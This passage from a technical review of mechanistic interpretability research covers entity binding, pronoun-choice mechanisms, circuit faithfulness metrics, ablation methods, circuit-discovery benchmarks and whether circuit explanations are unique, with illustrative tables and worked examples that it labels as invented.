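Suppose a text contains "San Marino" three times and "San Diego" once, and ends in "San". The training probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability in training | Share in the text | Score, τ = 1 | Score, τ = 5 | Score, τ = 10 |
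|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Diego | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.36 | −0.36 | 0.89 |
| Marino | 0.01 | 0.75 | −3.86 | −0.86 | 2.89 |

The model follows its training when the induction head is weak and the text when it is strong. At τ = 5 it predicts "Diego", which has moderate support from both training and the text. Because the formula uses shares rather than counts, if "San Marino" were the only such pair in the text, it would win whenever τ exceeded ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9, whether it had occurred once or ten times.

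Wang and Sato tested this with a trained two-layer transformer and prompts that paired one capital with two wrong countries. The model chose a country more often as its share of the pairings grew, and its preference switched from one country to the other when the shares were about equal. The model used what it had learned in training more often when the shares were equal, as the formula implies, because neither country then has much support. It also did so when one country had nearly all the occurrences, even though the formula gives the text the most weight in that case.

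The formula doesn't explain the frequency effects that Yu and colleagues found either. It assumes the model has stored the exact probabilities, so a rare country's capital would be stored as firmly as a common one's. It also covers only adjacent words, but the question about Poland separates the country from its capital.

### Keeping track of who has what

In ordinary text, a model often has to link words that are not adjacent and keep several such links apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds the same kind of marker, a binding ID, to words that belong together. For the entity e in pair number k,

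representation = f(e) + b(k)

Here f(e) encodes who the person is, and b(k) is a marker for the pair the person belongs to. The countries have their own markers for each pair. The researchers estimated the difference between the two pairs' markers by averaging over many passages, then swapped the markers in LLaMA-30B. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

| Markers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
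|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of markers made the model place Alice in Bangkok, and swapping both sets restored the original links. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Markers estimated on other tasks partly worked. In passages with three people, markers from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own markers and about 0.3 for random ones. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task for which the model uses a different mechanism.

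The markers seem to encode largely order. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents and asked what one box contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. Some of its heads pass the position of the box to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to attend to the object. The same circuit reproduced 88–97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

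An experiment on Llama-3-70B separated the position of an answer from the answer itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one example, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer to the question was "coffee". In a second story with other drinks, the right answer was "tea", which came first. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the vector evidently contained a pointer to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

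With longer lists, position alone is no longer enough to retrieve a linked word. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) distinguished three ways of retrieving the word and designed pairs of prompts for which each would give a different answer.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, in order | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea |
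| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

After a patch from the second prompt into the original, a positional mechanism would look up the second pair and output "jam". A lexical mechanism would look up Ann and output "ale". A reflexive mechanism, which holds a pointer to the answer word itself, would output "pie".

Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but only about 20% of the time in the middle, where many wrong answers came from neighbouring groups. A weighted sum of the three mechanisms predicted Gemma-2-2B's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and about 0.5 for giving every candidate the same probability. Similarity here is one minus the Jensen-Shannon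 divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, so a perfect match scores 1.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

Choosing a pronoun can involve both binding and stored associations. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied texts such as one that begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day". A distractor sentence then refers to a customer as "she", and the final sentence needs a pronoun for the technician. They tested three hypotheses:

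- Binding: the model retrieves the pronoun that the text linked to the technician ("they").
- Recency: it repeats the last pronoun ("she").
- Stereotype: it uses the pronoun that it associates with technicians from training ("he").

The researchers presented each text as a multiple-choice question to ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities of the three pronouns. A distractor lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 83% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93% to 82% in Qwen2.5-72B.

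The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) to look for the mechanisms inside the models. Ordinary patching replaces a whole vector or some of its entries, but a model may encode a concept in a direction that involves many entries. DAS searches for such directions.

1. Run the model on a base text and a source text, and save the residual stream of one layer for each.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them into new coordinates.
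3. Replace some of the base vector's coordinates with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the model finish.
5. Compare the model's pronoun with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjust R by gradient descent to make them agree.

For example, suppose the base vector is (1, 7), the source vector is (8, 6), and the new axes are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Along these axes, the base is (5, 5) and the source is (10, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (10, 5), which is (5, 10) in the original coordinates. Copying individual entries from the source to the base could not have produced this vector.

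In the original method, researchers have to choose how many coordinates to replace. Boundless DAS learns this number by giving each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

weight(i) = σ((i − c₁)/β) σ((c₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are learned boundaries. During training, Trinley and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1, which made the gradual boundaries sharp. Training produces a set of directions, or subspace, for each hypothesis. Its score is the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted pronoun.

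The paper uses three datasets of 14,400 items. Each is designed so that two of the hypotheses agree on the source text's pronoun, which isolates the third. The published examples don't all achieve this. Each source text shown contains only one pronoun, so binding and recency would both predict it, yet the paper lists different predictions for these two hypotheses in two of the datasets.

The researchers ran the full search on six models. In a preliminary search, the best layer for each hypothesis scored between 0.60 and 1.00, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among three pronouns. They then tested each trained subspace on all three datasets. The table shows the two datasets that separate the subspaces most clearly.

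| Model | Stereotype dataset: binding, stereotype, recency | Recency dataset: binding, stereotype, recency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65, 0.60, 0.32 | 0.55, 0.59, 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.13 | 0.47, 0.63, 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63, 0.68, 0.57 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.80, 0.82, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44, 0.70, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.14, 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94, 0.81, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.39, 0.90 |

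The recency subspace did best on the recency dataset and worst on the stereotype dataset in every model. The other two subspaces usually had similar scores. Differences in depth can't fully explain this, since all three subspaces came from the same layer in Llama and Gemma.

### What the mixture predicts

Trinley and colleagues then combined the hypotheses, following Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each pronoun's logit is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that predict it:

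logit(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With invented weights of 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 1.5 for stereotype, the technician prompt would give "she" 51%, "he" 31% and "they" 19%.

| Model | Full mixture | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
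| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
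| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

The paper concludes that the mixture explains 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour, but these figures are Jensen-Shannon similarities, not the percentage of pronouns predicted correctly. Two distributions can favour different pronouns and still be very similar by this measure. For example, the similarity between a distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% and one of 30%, 60% and 10% is 0.93. A single hypothesis also scores above 0.9 in most models, so the high scores are weak evidence that all three hypotheses are needed to explain a model's behaviour.

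Trinley and colleagues also conclude that binding contributes little, since leaving it out hardly changes the fit. But binding has one weight in the formula, while recency and stereotype each have three, one per pronoun, so those two can account for a general preference for a particular word. The mixture also describes runs in which the researchers replaced a whole residual stream vector, not ordinary runs or the subspaces from DAS.

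The models' ordinary answers suggest a larger role for binding. Gemma-2-9B correctly chose "they" in 81% of texts with a distractor. Choosing the most recent pronoun would never give "they" in these texts, because the distractor uses a different pronoun. Following stereotypes wouldn't either, because without context the model preferred "he" or "she" for every occupation. A general preference for "they" can't explain the result, because the model was also right 89% of the time for "he" and 71% for "she".

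The stereotype hypothesis also has a problem, because some models' measured stereotypes may not depend on occupation. The researchers determined each model's stereotypes by asking it to choose pronouns for 60 occupations without context. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all of them, including nurse, Qwen2.5-7B chose "he" for all except nurse, and OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for all but five. In these models, "stereotype" mostly means a general preference for one pronoun.

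### Do binding and stereotype share a route?

Trinley and colleagues attribute the overlap between binding and stereotype to the fact that both use the occupation to find a pronoun, binding from the text and stereotype from training. Recency can ignore the occupation. Drawing on the two kinds of copying that Feucht and colleagues described, they propose that binding and stereotype use heads that copy whole concepts, while recency uses heads that copy tokens. A shared output can't explain this overlap, because recency produces the same three pronouns, though it might explain the overlap between the circuits of Veloso and Schütze.

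To find the heads, the researchers swapped the order of the technician and customer sentences. They patched each head's output at the last token from one version into the other and measured how much this shifted the prediction toward the technician's pronoun (for concept copying) or the customer's (for token copying). They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on 50 new examples.

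| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Change after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94, 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98, 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98, 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88, 0.30 | −0.07 |

In most of the models, a small group of heads was therefore important for choosing the technician's pronoun. Token copying seemed to be spread across more heads. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 72 heads lowered accuracy by 0.36, from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads also lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which suggests this head was promoting the wrong pronoun.

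The search for concept heads favours heads that are sensitive to order and could overlook those that rely only on binding. The technician's pronoun is the same in both orders, so a head that relied only on binding would have much the same output in both, and patching it would change little. The ablations show that the selected heads matter, but not that they retrieve a linked occupation and pronoun.

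The evidence that stereotypes use these heads is even more indirect. Every prompt in the head experiments stated the technician's pronoun, so none tested the stereotype alone. The link depends on the similar DAS scores, and Trinley and colleagues did not directly measure the overlap between the subspaces. The separation of recency has better support, because it appeared in all six models. Researchers could test the shared route by taking a model whose preferences differ between occupations, removing the concept heads on prompts that state no pronoun, and checking whether the model's stereotyped choices change.

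## How complete and reliable the reported circuits are

Most of the circuits described so far come from one search method applied to one task, which makes them hard to compare. Hanna and colleagues ran three methods on the same six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG and the slower procedure that both approximate, which patches every edge separately. The tasks included two familiar ones, choosing a pronoun after prompts like "The nurse said that" and naming a country from its capital, as in "Tirana, the capital of".

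No method was best on every task. When the model had to choose between two names, circuits from real patching soon reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. For pronouns, patching had a smaller advantage, and only in circuits with up to 500 edges. For capitals, EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.

The same faithfulness score can mean different things on different tasks, because the corrupted run sets the zero point. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, gives the score of a circuit that favors neither of the two answers.

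| Task | Logit difference, clean prompt | Logit difference, corrupted prompt | Faithfulness with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun for a profession | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
| Country from its capital | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Choice between two names | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The pronoun score is so high because the corrupted prompts contain "man" or "woman", and the model's correct response to those words accounts for most of the score's range. On this task, a circuit can reach the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aim for with a logit difference of 0.27, less than a third of the model's own preference, so it can count as faithful after losing most of the bias it is supposed to explain.

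### Shared components and faithfulness

Researchers have often judged a search method by how many components its circuits share with one found by hand, but high overlap does not guarantee high faithfulness. On a task about choosing between names, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of zero. On a task about dates, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

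A few connections matter far more than the rest. In the test, every edge outside the circuit carries the signal from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit lacks the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, that MLP processes the corrupted prompt and passes the wrong information to every later component that relies on it. EAP missed this edge on a grammar task and found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, although its circuits overlapped heavily with those from real patching.

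Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. The circuits for capitals and for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, probably because the category circuit is much larger. By contrast, the circuits for naming a country from its capital and a capital from its country each worked well on the other task, so GPT-2 small seems to use similar mechanisms in both directions, at least for facts that probably appeared in both orders in its training data.

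### What the ablation adds to the task

The score also depends on the type of ablation. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the score is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. A circuit for "Beats Music is owned by" contributes 3.0 to the logit difference between "Apple" and "Google". Components outside the circuit add 1.0 whatever company the prompt names, and another 0.5 because this prompt names Beats Music. On a corrupted prompt about YouTube, which Google owns, that 0.5 becomes −0.5.

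| Treatment of everything outside the circuit | Outside contribution (invented) | Logit difference (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 1.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Set to zero | 0.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Set to the mean over many companies | 1.0 | 4.0 | 89% |
| Set to the value on the corrupted prompt | 0.5 | 3.5 | 78% |

Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply everything, including the general preference for "Apple". Mean ablation and corrupted-prompt ablation both supply that preference from outside the circuit, but corrupted-prompt ablation also adds some evidence for the wrong answer.

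Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured such effects on published circuits. They compared seven earlier studies, including those by Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between names, which had originally scored 87% with mean ablation of components.

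| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the means | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

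The first change matters most because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, which makes ablating edges the more direct test of their hypothesis. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave differently from the model on many prompts.

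A factual recall circuit in Pythia-2.8b, meant to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, did worse. With corrupted-prompt ablation it got 0% right, far below its accuracy with mean ablation. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport, so everything outside the circuit pushed the output towards a wrong answer. This result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where recall happens, not to reproduce the whole behaviour.

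Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler had written it into the weights. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under corrupted-prompt ablation, which preserves it. Search methods that seemed to make errors when judged by the zero-ablation circuit recovered the corrupted-prompt circuit perfectly.

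Neurons present the same problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. The same objection applies to any study that only sets neurons to zero. It applies less to the gender neurons of Veloso and Schütze, since in Olmo replacing them with their averages also did considerable damage.

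### Token positions and compensation

Most automated methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, although recall depends on different processing at the subject and at the end of the prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, so the method leaves it out of the circuit. An edge that matters slightly at many positions can also outrank one that matters a lot at a single position.

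They measured both errors for the task of choosing between names in GPT-2 small. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and overestimation changed 17.5%, while using different samples of the data changed less than 4%. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge separately at each position and includes the connections through which attention moves information between positions. On the task about dates, it matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP with circuits orders of magnitude smaller. Part of this reduction comes from how they count edges, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every position.

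Scoring positions separately requires prompts whose tokens line up, and they don't when one subject has two tokens and another has five. Haklay and colleagues therefore label spans of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and add up the scores within each span.

Compensation is harder to correct for. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar response in later layers as the Hydra effect. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference and its backup contributes 0.2 (again, invented numbers). If the backup's contribution rises to 1.6 when the main head is ablated, the total falls by only 0.6, and the main head appears to contribute less than a third of what it actually does. The backup is also easy to miss, because it contributes little while the main head is intact. A circuit that omits it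 is incomplete but can still be faithful.

Removing a whole circuit gives other components less chance to compensate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying from context in five Pythia models. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Any backups these models have for copying weren't enough on their own.

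### Which search methods work best

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on fixed models, prompts and corruptions. Its four circuit tasks are choosing between names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. None tests gender bias or recall of simple facts about a subject.

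The benchmark tests each method at many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion k of the edges, its two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k going from 0 to 1.

CPR (the circuit performance ratio) increases when a circuit includes components that help the model, so higher is better. CMD (the circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so zero is best, and overshooting the model makes the score worse. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that overshoots by a wide margin, with a faithfulness of 3.48.

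The researchers also trained a model to implement a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. The table shows this score first and CMD in the remaining columns.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
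| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG on inputs, the version Hanna and colleagues introduced, did best on average across both measures. Patching every edge did very well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, plain EAP was slightly better than EAP-IG on inputs at recovering the known circuit. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that reproducing behaviour and finding the right edges are partly separate achievements.

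Later methods have improved on these scores unevenly. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on eight methods from three teams. For choosing between names in GPT-2 small, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG on inputs. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and chose from the rest by optimisation. This gave some of the lowest distances, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs.

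A high rank on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success on other tasks. In the copying study, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's poor results to keeping the highest-scoring edges even if they don't connect. Hanna and colleagues had avoided that problem by building circuits outwards from the output, so the poor results may come more from how the edges were selected than from how they were scored.

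### Components with several jobs

A model can use the same components for different tasks, although a circuit diagram can suggest that each task has its own. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for choosing between names with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects listed in the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, about 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same, and the circuits worked in largely the same way. In GPT-2 small, head L10H0 also takes part in more than one task, contributing to both copying and factual recall.

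The 78% figure counts heads, not the connections between them. In the comparison by Hanna and colleagues, all pairs of tasks shared at least a quarter of their components, but often only 5–15% of their edges. Tasks may also share components because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for two of its tasks, which both require a yes or no. The overlap between the circuits for factual and stereotypical gender may have the same explanation.

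A single circuit can mix several skills. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that natural examples of induction may also involve arithmetic, so the search picks up arithmetic components too. They kept only the paths that appeared with the original text and disappeared in altered versions without the induction skill. Removing these paths from GPT-2 small's circuits changed almost every prediction, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. "The circuit for induction" can therefore mean either everything the model needs for a set of prompts or only the part specific to induction.

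### Whether a circuit explanation is unique

Several circuits for the same task may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also proposed two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for each inside the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly in several places. Trinley and colleagues used the same kind of test for their pronoun hypotheses, so a high score on it doesn't rule out a different explanation.

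One reply is that the tests were too weak. Hanna and colleagues expect that many circuits can be faithful but few will also be complete. This is plausible because a complete circuit must include backups and components that oppose the answer. They also acknowledge that testing completeness takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which extra ablations to use.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a different defence, that the mechanism stays the same even though the circuits vary. In their task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and must continue with D. They ran ACDC three times for each of four bands of word frequency and for a mixed control. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Yet the edges that most bands had in common recovered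 at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Of the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, 85–100% were common to all conditions.

Edges found for only one band were general-purpose, since adding them to the common core helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The same tests detected a real difference in small transformers trained on two rules, copying from the prompt and giving a memorised answer. Those models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The conclusion depends on testing individual edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

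This defence covers changes in the input under one search method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis itself and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Some disagreement between methods may still be harmless. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two attribution methods shared 42% of edges and 54% of components, far more than expected by chance, which could mean that several sets of edges perform the same function. Overlap alone cannot show whether they do, so researchers would have to run each circuit under the conditions used to find the others.

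Yavuz found that different neurons within a single group could cause the same change in a model's answer. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simple question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, into a harder one, such as who opposes that character. The model's preferred answer to the harder question then switched from "Scar" to "Simba", and similar switches occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. This was more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, though he chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data.

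Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict or control behaviour and doesn't have to be unique. By that standard, it matters how far the control extends. Yavuz's groups still worked when he rephrased the same question, but had much weaker effects on other questions of the same kind.
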